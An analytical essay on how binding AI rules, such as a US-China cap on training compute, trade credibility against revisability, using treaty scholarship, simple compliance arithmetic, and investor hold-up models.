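# Credible Commitment and Revisability in Binding AI Rules

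## What binding AI rules promise, and why promises fail

A binding rule on artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise about future conduct. Two governments may promise each other not to build certain systems. A legislature may forbid some uses of AI, as the European Union did in its AI Act, which tells companies what to expect for years ahead. Much of the benefit comes from what others do because they expect the rule to last, and they have little reason to expect that if its makers can drop it next month. But a rule that is hard to drop is also hard to fix, and some of these rules will rest on mistakes because people have only a few years' experience with the systems the rules govern.

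### A cap on computing power

Suppose two rival states lead the world in AI and agree to cap the computing power that anyone under their control may use to train a new model. Each would gain from racing ahead alone and fears what the other might build. Before signing, both will want to know who may change the cap, who may leave the agreement, and what happens in five years.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. Their treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation).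 By the estimate they use, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so developers had already exceeded the proposed cap.

Changing the cap requires the consent of a council on which both states hold a veto. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of a technical body may change the cap immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The wording covers raises as well as cuts, so somebody could argue that raising the cap was the safer choice if a third country were about to overtake both members. Either state may leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and during those months it must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The treaty has no end date, though the council holds a review conference every three years.

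Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes much the same cap on very different terms. Finke's agreement runs for five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for loosening the cap. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by then, they either extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state can leave on four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and a longer wait could hold a member back while an outsider caught up. Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice, to give the remaining parties time to ensure that the departing state cannot race. Both reasons seem sound, but they conflict over how long the notice period should be.

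No such cap exists. In September 2026, Campbell judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for narrower cooperation (*The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, 2026). Days later, China and the United States agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, ABC News reported (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

### Whom the promise has to convince

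Each state will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) roughly estimates when two racing states might both stay inside an agreement. A perceived 10 percent chance of catastrophe could be enough, provided that each side values winning the race only about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and that breaking out first gives it no more than a 75 percent chance of winning. The estimate depends heavily on those conditions. A government that thinks the winner takes everything would reject the figure of one and a half, and a rival that knew this would have less reason to trust it.

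The other audience is firms and investors, who spend money on the expectation that a rule will last. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be kept in a monitored facility. Suppose a company pays to move its chips, redesigns its products around small models and lays off its large-scale training staff. If the two states drop the cap after two years, the company has lost that money and fallen behind any competitor that quietly kept a training team together. Companies can foresee this, and Finke points out that developers who feel sure an agreement will lapse could spend its final months or years preparing to expand. The other state's inspectors would presumably notice the construction, so firms' doubts about the rule can lead the rival state to doubt it too.

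A rival mostly fears that the cap will loosen, and may welcome a power to tighten it overnight. But an investor can lose from a change in either direction, so anyone financing a data centre has to price in the risk that this power will be used.

### Credibility, revisability and erosion

A *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest, or because breaking it will do the promiser too much harm. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it only by the belief, as a pledge that adversaries expect the promiser to uphold, and adds that in game theory this belief depends on whether keeping the promise will be rational when the time comes. Even a government that makes a promise sincerely can later face a situation in which keeping it looks foolish.

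*Revisability* is how easily someone can lawfully change, suspend or end a rule. *Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary rule of its kind, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote instead of the usual simple majority. Entrenchment can help make a promise credible, but it only makes lawful changes harder. Either state could still run a secret training programme without changing the text of the cap.

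*Erosion* is the weakening of a rule under pressure while the reasons for it remain. In honest correction, the people responsible change a rule because they learn that it was wrong or that the danger has passed. The two can look the same from outside. For example, the council might raise the cap tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, in its third year. Tests may have shown that models just below the old cap were harmless, and safety research may have advanced enough to justify a careful increase. Or developers in both countries may have lobbied for two years until the council gave in, and its staff then looked for studies to cite. The council would publish much the same announcement either way, and some of its members might not be sure which account was true.

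Pressure can also hold a rule in place. Finke expects companies with a stake in AI to work towards meeting any *relaxation condition* (a condition in an agreement that loosens its restrictions once met), whatever its purpose, but also thinks some actors might spend money to keep a cap after safe development had become possible. If the condition were a run of years without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. A rule's survival alone is therefore weak evidence that it is still needed, just as its loosening alone is weak evidence of erosion.

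### Who can undo a treaty, a statute, a regulation or a pledge

The value of a promise depends partly on who can take it back. No party can rewrite a treaty alone. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general law of treaties, a treaty can end, or a party can leave, either as the treaty itself provides or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty doesn't mention leaving, a state generally may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to. A state can also plead that circumstances have changed fundamentally, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, their consent rested on the old circumstances, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks that an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify as such a change. Treaties can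 also set their own amendment procedures, as the Council of Europe's convention on AI does, and some of these procedures let a change take effect without every party's approval.

A later legislative majority can usually repeal a statute by the same procedure that passed it, even if foreign governments or investors expected it to last, but a government without that majority cannot. A regulation made under a statute is subordinate to it and can be changed faster. The ministry or agency that issued the regulation can normally rewrite it, within the powers the statute gives and after any consultation the law requires. The legislature can override the agency, and a court can strike the regulation down if the agency exceeded its powers.

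A voluntary pledge lasts as long as its maker wants it to. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. An endorsement creates no legal duty by itself, and a company that went back on it would mainly damage its reputation. Spoken understandings between heads of state are in a similar position. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. It is therefore hard to say what would count as breaking the agreement.

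The two-state cap would probably need several of these forms at once. The states would bind each other by treaty, and each would need domestic law to bind its own companies, with regulations for the technical detail. If one legislature repealed its statute, that state would breach the treaty as soon as it let a forbidden training run go ahead, but its companies might not be breaking any domestic law.

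### Why AI sharpens the conflict

Rules on most subjects go out of date slowly enough for ordinary review to keep up, but AI is changing much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that pace held, the horizon would grow about tenfold during a twelve-month notice period and about a thousandfold between two review conferences three years apart. A cap that worked would slow this growth, as intended. Estimates of individual horizons are uncertain, but the trend is more reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran an earlier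 METR analysis with the uncertainty about human completion times included, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

Expert judgement also goes out of date quickly. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. In November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her original guess. But METR had used a new and harder set of tasks, so the two numbers are not really comparable, and it isn't clear whether she was more wrong in January or in March. An official setting a legal threshold in either month would have known no more than she did.

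A fixed compute cap also becomes looser in effect as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, or by a factor of 243 over five years. A model trained at the cap in the fifth year would then match one that needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty began. To keep capability where it started, the council would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the 10²² at which the draft begins to require approval for training. The draft also restricts the research behind these gains, so the real drift should be slower. But the cap would still have to be lowered repeatedly, and every lasting cut needs both states' agreement. A state that wanted a looser cap could therefore get one by vetoing cuts, without having to propose an increase.

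The temptation to break the promise may grow as well. Patell and Guest study a different promise, an American pledge not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, but two of the problems they describe also apply to the cap. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty that deters a state today may not deter it once AI has made it far richer and stronger, so a government that meant to cheat could keep its word until cheating was worth the penalty. The *type shift problem* is that a government's intentions can change. Leaders lose office, and those who stay may want more as they become able to get more, so even good evidence about a government's present aims is a poor guide to its aims in five years.

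Patell and Guest do not think this makes commitment hopeless. Rivals who doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage need less reassurance, and a promise may only have to hold until the strategic situation changes. That seems right, but it helps least when one side is sure the other is about to win, which is the case people fear most.

### The worry about premature entrenchment

Making early rules very hard to change is the obvious remedy if promises are this fragile, but it may also lock in a mistaken understanding of the technology or the interests of whoever wrote the rules.

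The cap uses training computation as a stand-in for danger, and that measure could prove wrong. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and they describe many of their own numbers as guesses. They also see early signs that developers can get better results by using more computation when a model runs, which a limit on training does not restrict. The definitions could fail too, because a ban confined to machine learning might lead researchers to look for methods it doesn't cover. If nobody could revise the cap, after some years it might forbid harmless work and allow dangerous work.

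As for interests, the draft gives the United States and China the only initial seats on the council, and other members may recommend amendments but cannot vote on them. The terms may also favour one of these two countries over the other. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. A cap that stops larger training runs but lets existing models operate could preserve whatever lead one side had at signing. Yet Scher and colleagues count the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal, so it isn't obvious which side the cap would favour. That uncertainty gives negotiators more reason to be wary of terms they can't reopen.

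These problems are not a reason to wait. Scher and colleagues want strict limits early because the world may not get a second chance if it crosses a catastrophic threshold, and because chips spread further with every year of delay. They add that their agreement would permit a long halt even if leaders later decided that a shorter one was enough. But under their draft, either state with a veto could block a shorter halt, and one might by then prefer the cap for reasons unrelated to safety. Older treaties offer little help in writing better terms for ending the agreement. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose.

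## When hard-to-change rules are worth their cost

A government that has signed the cap on training computation must decide each year whether to keep to it or abandon it and race. Entrenching the cap helps only if it changes that decision, and it makes mistakes harder to fix. Simple arithmetic can show roughly when the benefit outweighs this drawback.

### The condition for keeping a promise

Suppose a state that breaks the agreement makes a one-off gain, g, such as the lead it builds before its rival notices. It also incurs an exit cost, c, which covers sanctions, lost reputation and any other harm except the loss of cooperation. Breaking the agreement also ends that cooperation, which was worth b a year more to the state than open racing. Governments care less about later years than about this one, so each year's benefit counts for only a fraction, d, of the same benefit a year earlier.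 If d is 0.8, cooperation worth 10 this year counts as 8 next year and 6.4 the year after.

If the rival never cooperates again, the state loses b·d + b·d² + b·d³ and so on without end. That series adds up to b·d/(1−d). (Multiplying the series by d removes its first term, so the sum minus d times the sum must equal b·d.) The state therefore keeps its promise as long as

g ≤ c + b·d/(1−d)

Suppose g = 50, b = 10 and d = 0.8. Future cooperation is then worth 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40. With no exit cost, the state breaks the agreement because it gains 50 and loses only 40. With an exit cost of 15, it complies because breaking the agreement would lose it 55, more than the 50 it would gain.

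Suppose AI becomes powerful enough that a head start is worth 100. An exit cost of 15 would no longer keep the state in the agreement, and it would have to rise to 60 to do so. The gain from leaving and the exit cost can also change while an agreement is in force. In the power shift problem, for example, a state grows strong enough that the penalty that once deterred it no longer does.

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) thinks the advantage from defecting in a race to superintelligence could be "tremendous", and proposes that states publicly agree to punish any defector by more than it gained. That would set c above g however large g was, so the condition would hold even for a government that cared nothing about future cooperation. But a state with a decisive lead may be impossible to punish. Manheim's answer is that the agreement would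 also specify how a future superintelligence should remedy the defection that produced it. This would deter a government only if it believed the superintelligence would take those terms seriously, and the government might well not believe that.

The discount factor d reflects both impatience and the chance that the agreement will collapse. If a government values next year at 0.95 of this one but expects a 16 percent chance of collapse each year, it should use a d of about 0.8 (0.95 × 0.84). If the yearly chance of collapse fell to 5 percent, d would rise to about 0.90 and future cooperation would be worth about 93 instead of 40. Together with the exit cost of 15, that would keep the government in the agreement even when g is 100. So entrenchment can work by making people expect the rule to last, as well as by raising the exit cost. Conversely, a government that expects the rule to erode has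 less to lose by breaking out now.

### Adding the cost of rigidity

None of this counts the harm a durable rule does if it is wrong. Compare two invented designs for the same rule. The easy rule has a 40 percent chance of eroding, but if it proves mistaken its makers can correct it in one year. The hard rule has only a 10 percent chance of eroding, but correction takes six years. Erosion costs 100 and each year under a mistaken rule costs 10. If p is the chance that the rule is mistaken, the expected costs are:

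- easy rule: 0.4 × 100 + p × 1 × 10 = 40 + 10p
- hard rule: 0.1 × 100 + p × 6 × 10 = 10 + 60p

The hard rule is cheaper when 10 + 60p is less than 40 + 10p, which means when p is below 60 percent.

| Chance that the rule is mistaken | Expected cost, easy rule | Expected cost, hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42 | 22 |
| 60% | 46 | 46 |
| 80% | 48 | 58 |

Sixty percent looks generous, since a legislature presumably wouldn't pass a rule it thought more likely wrong than right. On these numbers, nearly every rule worth adopting would be worth entrenching, though this result is fragile.

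The model counts the full 100 for erosion even when the rule was a mistake, though eroding a bad rule may do no harm. If the 100 is counted only when the rule was sound, the expected costs become 40(1−p) + 10p and 10(1−p) + 60p, and the threshold falls to 37.5 percent. The model also holds the yearly cost of a mistake constant for six years, but AI moves fast enough that this cost could easily grow. If it doubled every year, the six-year total would be 630 instead of 60, and with erosion counted as in the original model, the hard rule would win only if the chance of a mistake were below 5 percent.

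Other changes favour the hard rule. If erosion could lead to a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, the hard rule would be better however likely the mistake, because six wasted years at 10 each would lose only 60. This assumes that the mistake is excessive strictness. If the rule is too lax instead and takes six years to tighten, the delay could lead to the catastrophe that entrenchment was meant to prevent.

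The erosion figures also depend on how tempting it is to break the rule. The comparison depends on the gap between the two designs' erosion rates, which is 30 percentage points here. If AI made breaking the rule so attractive that the easy rule eroded 70 percent of the time and the hard rule 60 percent, the gap would shrink to 10 points and the threshold would fall to 20 percent. Strong temptation can therefore weaken the case for entrenchment, even though it is usually the reason people want to entrench a rule.

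### States choose which promises to make

The model takes the content of the rule as given, which leaves out an effect that is harder to quantify. Negotiators decide how much to promise and for how long at the same time, and a state that fears being trapped can insist on a weaker rule or refuse to sign.

Political scientists who study the *rational design* of treaties argue that states choose flexible or rigid terms to suit the problem they face. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, emphasizes uncertainty, meaning how likely it is that events outside anyone's control will change who gains from the agreement, or that nobody will know how it works until they have tried it. She argues that a fixed term can make a promise more credible when this uncertainty is high, because each party can tolerate keeping it until the set date for renegotiation.

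Her best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. The quotas also determined voting weights, so a permanent division would have been nearly impossible to negotiate. A limited term let everybody sign. The members changed the distribution of quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. The United States, which joined to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, would probably have refused an indefinite commitment.

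For broader evidence, Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. Separate teams coded the problems that states faced and the terms they chose, so that knowledge of one could not bias judgements of the other. About 60 percent of the agreements dealt with high uncertainty, and those were more likely to have a fixed term. This is good evidence about what states choose, but weaker evidence that fixed terms would work for AI, where the gain from cheating could be far larger than a coffee exporter's gain from exceeding its quota.

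A fixed term also seems to clash with the compliance condition, because in the last year of an agreement there is no future cooperation left to lose. With the original numbers and a five-year term, the four years after the first are worth about 24 to the state. Adding the exit cost of 15 brings the total loss from cheating to about 39, which is less than the gain of 50, so the state would cheat from the start. The coffee agreements avoided this problem because their members expected to negotiate another one, so cooperation could continue after each text expired. Finke's proposed five-year cap would need the same expectation, and it is not obvious that two rivals would have it while either could let the agreement end.

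Koremenos's argument fits AI in one respect, since few subjects are more uncertain. But *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them, which is a less comfortable reason why treaties tend to survive. The paper was answering scholars who had found that states mostly obey their treaties with little enforcement, and who concluded that enforcement matters little. It compares their inference to that of a school board member who hears about as few wrong notes from her own district's orchestras, which now rehearse far less, as from those in a rival district that has made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsal matters little. Her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

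To allow for this, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states would each charge 100 percent tariffs without an agreement, and each punishes cheating by withdrawing cooperation for some number of periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5 percent cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figure depends on the model's functions, but the pattern carries over to the compliance condition, where a more ambitious promise raises both b and g, and c has to make up the difference if g rises faster.

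The arms control record supports them fairly well. SALT II, the American–Soviet agreement of 1979, required cuts in launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly as both sides had planned. Even the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, looks shallower in their account, because most of the emissions cuts came before ratification.

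They concede that some deep agreements had no enforcement provisions. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe, and START cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent. They reply that the Soviet system used as the baseline for comparison had ceased to exist. That reply works better for START, signed in 1991, than for the missile treaty, signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

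Oil pollution at sea is a better case for hard-to-change rules. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on discharges from tankers had little success. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check. Ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Almost all tanker owners installed the tanks, despite having strong reasons not to.

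The selection objection is a reason for caution in applying the history of treaties to AI. A cap that developers had already exceeded when it was drafted would be a deep promise by any measure, and high compliance with treaties that mostly recorded existing plans is poor evidence that states would keep to such a cap. If the two states instead set a cap well above anything they intended to train, they might comply perfectly for years without anybody learning whether the agreement could restrain them.

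### Whether promises that are harder to make last longer

American law allows a rough comparison of international commitments that are easy to make and ones that are hard to make. A treaty in the American sense needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, while a *congressional-executive agreement* needs only ordinary majorities in both houses and usually rests on an earlier statute. Either form can bind the United States under international law.

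Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long treaties and executive agreements last, using agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko used a method from medical research on patient survival and counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list. Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after Nyarko accounted for the subject, the partner country, the president and whether different parties controlled the branches of government. Nyarko takes this as evidence that a treaty is a stronger form of promise.

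But an agreement can drop off the list for many reasons, most of which don't involve a broken promise. Suppose the United States made 100 treaties and 100 executive agreements, that 20 of the treaties and 70 of the executive agreements had three-year terms, and that every party kept every promise. After five years, the list would still include 80 treaties but only 30 executive agreements.

Koremenos argues that something like this happened. Many executive agreements were short deals to sell surplus American crops abroad. Taiwan signed four between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the goods and quantities each time, and the cooperation outlasted each agreement. Among the 76 agreements in her sample that involved the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have a fixed term. The coffee treaty, which demanded real changes in behaviour,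 is no longer on the State Department's list. The convention against racial discrimination, which she thinks demanded much less of the United States, is still listed.

Staying on the list doesn't prove much either. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, points out that a state can violate an agreement, or everyone can forget about it, without anybody removing it from the list. The list also doesn't distinguish an American withdrawal from a withdrawal by the other party or a decision by both to replace the text. Nyarko's partial defence is that parties who doubt each other may choose a short term for that reason. Swaine accepts that this could happen but sees no way to tell how often.

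Swaine also questions the usual explanation for why a treaty would be the stronger promise, which is that a president who wins over two thirds of the Senate shows foreign governments that the United States is serious. In two well-known arms control cases, SALT II and the 2002 treaty on strategic offensive weapons, the demand for a treaty came from American senators rather than from the Soviet Union or Russia. Senators may insist on a vote when an agreement is important, and important agreements may last longer whatever their form. There is also some dispute over whether a treaty is harder to leave. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway has argued that a president can withdraw from a treaty more easily than from a congressional-executive agreement.

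So the study shows a difference in how long agreements last, and Nyarko is careful about claiming a cause. A fairer test would compare agreements on the same subject with the same written duration, and count only those the United States broke or left. Until someone does that, a government designing an AI agreement has little reason to think that a two-thirds vote would by itself make the promise more likely to be kept.

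### Whether the United States and China want to be bound

The compliance condition may be easier to meet than talk of an AI race suggests. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for the United States and China. Their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

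A commentary in Fortune (2026) reaches a similar view using the *stag hunt*, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. If both hunt the stag, neither gains by leaving, so g is zero or less and the agreement needs no exit cost. It can still fail if the hunters don't trust each other. Say a share of the stag is worth 10, a rabbit is worth 7, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag then makes sense only if the other hunter is at least 70 percent likely to join. Good inspection could give each side that confidence, and an entrenched text would matter mostly as reassurance.

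The disagreement is therefore about whether a state could gain by racing while the other held back. If the winner of such a race would probably lose control of what it had built, the stag hunt is a reasonable model. If a government expects to keep control and dominate its rival, it faces the large g of the earlier example, and it will still be tempted to race even when shown that mutual restraint would leave both countries better off. Two governments could also disagree about which game they are in, and the one that feared losing control would have good reason not to trust the other.

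Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that states will bind themselves before their interests align. Writing before the talks between the United States and China in autumn 2026, Leicht argues that the United States needs little from other countries on AI, and that verification would require both powers to expose secrets they increasingly want to guard. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is. An agreement that officials negotiate as consumer regulation can collapse when their leaders start to see AI as a security issue, and Leicht thinks the EU's AI Act nearly failed for a similar reason. Leicht considers a series of narrow deals, made in a hurry after something has gone wrong, more likely, and would have experts prepare short, separable proposals for that moment. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed on in September 2026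 is narrow, and it is too recent to say whether it will lead to anything broader.

One of Leicht's precedents is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the major powers' warships. Leicht argues that it became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. But Downs and colleagues use the same treaty as an example of widespread cheating. It allowed battle cruisers to be converted into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers were closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, and one of its cruisers exceeded its announced size by a fifth. The two accounts are compatible, because countries can sign a treaty when their interests align, but the compliance condition must also hold in every later year.

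Governments can also use pressure to align interests. Salib wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal on the pace of AI. In terms of the compliance condition, such a threat makes racing less attractive to China and could serve as a penalty for leaving the deal after signing. The threat would not hold the United States to its side of the bargain, so China would need comparable leverage over the United States. And if the threat were the main reason China had signed, the deal would last only as long as American leaders were willing to accept the consequences of carrying it out.

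## Why governments break promises to firms and investors

A state that thinks its rival has broken an agreement to cap computing power can go back to racing, and that threat gives the rival a reason to keep the agreement. A company that built a monitored data centre because of the cap can't threaten the government in the same way, because it can't move the building and will usually lose less by running it on worse terms than by shutting it down.

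### Time inconsistency and hold-up

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government may later want to break a promise even if it is honest, well informed and shares the public's aims. In one example, it would be best if nobody built on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But people can see that once houses are there, it will make sense to protect them. They build, and the government pays for the levees. This problem is called *time inconsistency*, because the policy that is best to announce today is no longer best to carry out once others have acted on it.

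The same problem can arise in many ways with AI. Suppose a government promises developers that it will keep their safety test results confidential. Once it has the results, it could have a good reason to break the promise, because publishing them might help every other developer fix the same flaw. Developers who foresee this will run fewer tests or write less down.

*Hold-up* is the form this problem takes when one side has already spent money it can't get back. Suppose a government asks a company to build a secure facility for testing dangerous models, and promises a fee of 30 a year. The facility costs 100 to build and 5 a year to run, so at the promised fee the company recovers its 100 in four years. But once the facility is open, the company will keep running it for any fee above 5, so a finance minister who needs savings could cut the fee to 10. The company would then need twenty years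 to recover its money. If it expects the cut, it won't build the facility, and both sides lose a deal that would have benefited them.

The main restraint on a government breaking its promises is that future investors will look at how it treated earlier investors. This is the value of future cooperation in the compliance condition. The restraint is weak when a minister expects to leave office soon, or when the government thinks it already has all the facilities it needs.

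### A safety investment that depends on a rule

Governments can also hurt investors by dropping a rule. Suppose a law forbids companies to sell AI models to hospitals without extensive safety testing, and a firm is deciding whether to spend 100 on the tests. If the rule stays, the investment returns 130, because competitors who skip the tests can't sell. If the legislature drops the rule, it returns only 60. The tests still catch some faults, but cheaper rivals take many of the customers. If q is the chance that the rule stays, the expected return is:

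130q + 60(1 − q) = 60 + 70q

This exceeds 100 only when q is above 40/70, or about 57 percent. A firm that thinks the rule has an even chance of lasting expects 95 and doesn't invest, even though the law is still in force. The threshold is higher for spending that is useful only under the rule. If the tests returned 20 after repeal instead of 60, the firm would need to be about 73 percent confident that the rule would last.

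Doubt of this kind can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the rule has a 70 percent chance of lasting if most firms have invested, because they will lobby to keep out untested competitors, but only a 40 percent chance if few have. If investing is worthwhile at 70 percent but not at 40, firms will invest when they expect most others to and hold back when they don't, and either expectation will prove correct.

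Suppose that instead of deciding now or never, the firm can wait a year for the legislature to vote on the rule. If it thinks the rule is 60 percent likely to stay, investing now brings an expected profit of 2. If it waits and invests only after a favourable vote, it has a 60 percent chance of a profit of 30, which is worth 18, or about 16 when discounted at 10 percent for the year. The firm therefore waits, even though investing now has a positive expected profit.

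Economists call this advantage the *option value* of waiting, and it exists because the firm can't recover its money after a bad result. With these numbers, investing now is better than waiting only if 70q − 40 is more than about 27q, so the firm must be roughly 94 percent sure of the rule. Waiting is less attractive if competitors who test first would take some of the profit. If they would take half, the threshold would fall to about 71 percent, and AI markets probably move fast enough for this to matter. A law can also require the tests immediately, though firms could still put off anything beyond the legal minimum.

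A scheduled review of a rule can therefore delay investment more than a vague worry that the rule might change. Investors under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada have this reason to wait before each of its reviews. The EU's 2026 decision to delay some of the AI Act's duties presumably favoured companies that had put off preparing for them.

Some direct evidence supports the basic mechanism. In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Fabrizio (2013) studied American states that required utilities to buy renewable power. These laws produced less new investment in states that had earlier passed and then repealed a reform of their electricity markets. The comparison is useful because the states had similar renewable power laws but different records of keeping reforms in place.

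A similar test for AI would have to separate the effect of doubt about a rule's survival from that of the rule's cost. Total spending on data centres can't do this, since high expected profits could hide the effect of doubt. A simple before-and-after comparison can't do it either. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture investment in technology firms fell in the EU relative to the United States after the EU's data protection law took effect, but investors may have disliked the cost of complying or been unsure how regulators would apply the law.

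### Tying the government's hands

One classic remedy is to divide power so that nobody can break the promise alone. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) studies England before and after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings forced subjects to lend them money and often repaid late. After the revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, yet the interest rate fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade.

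Dividing power helps a government keep a promise only if someone with a veto wants it kept. Stasavage (2007) argues in *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* that lenders felt safe mainly when the Whigs, the party closer to the government's creditors, controlled Parliament. Similarly, a second chamber or a coalition partner would protect an AI safety rule only if it supported the rule. Either could also block the repeal of a rule that turned out to be mistaken.

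*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compares telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. Levy and Spiller argue that investors need limits on the regulator's discretion, obstacles to changing the regulatory system, and a body such as an independent court to enforce both. Chile wrote a detailed method for setting prices into a statute. Britain put its price limits into the company's licence, which the regulator could not change without the company's consent or an inquiry by the competition authority. Levy and Spiller accept that the rigid versions of these arrangements give up flexibility, but think some countries cannot attract private investment without them. That inflexibility was probably tolerable for telephone lines, but a safety test written into a twenty-year AI licence could be useless within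 two years.

A legislature can also hand decisions to an *independent agency*, whose officials don't face elections and have a narrower job than ministers do. This keeps the rule easy to update while removing some of the temptation to break it. But the legislature can replace the agency's head, cut its budget or take its powers back. And if investors trust an agency because it is friendly to industry, a rival state may be very unlikely to trust it to enforce a cap.

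Finally, a government can promise *compensation* if it changes the terms. In the hospital example, a payment of 20 on repeal would raise the firm's return in that case to 80 and lower its threshold from 57 to 40 percent. A payment of 40 would remove the risk of loss. But the firm would then have no reason to avoid the investment even if it knew the rule was about to be repealed, so the public would be insuring it against a loss it could foresee. Compensation also makes a government hesitate to correct a mistake, and investors will discount the promise if they doubt the government will pay.

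### A limit the regulator would still want later

Another approach is to look for a rule that the government has no reason to abandon. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, find one in a mathematical model of a firm scaling up a new technology. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. People learn about it by using it on a larger scale and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up can't be reversed. The firm gains more than society does if things go well, or suffers less if they go badly, so it takes risks that society would not. The firm may also know more than the regulator.

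Their policy is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. It neither taxes nor rewards anything below the cap, which changes as evidence comes in.

The paper's first theorem is that no other policy guarantees a better worst-case outcome, whatever the firm knows and however far its interests diverge from society's. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can do no better than its own preferred path. If the firm knows more and chooses to go slower than the cap, society gains, because even a firm inclined to take risks has found a reason to hold back.

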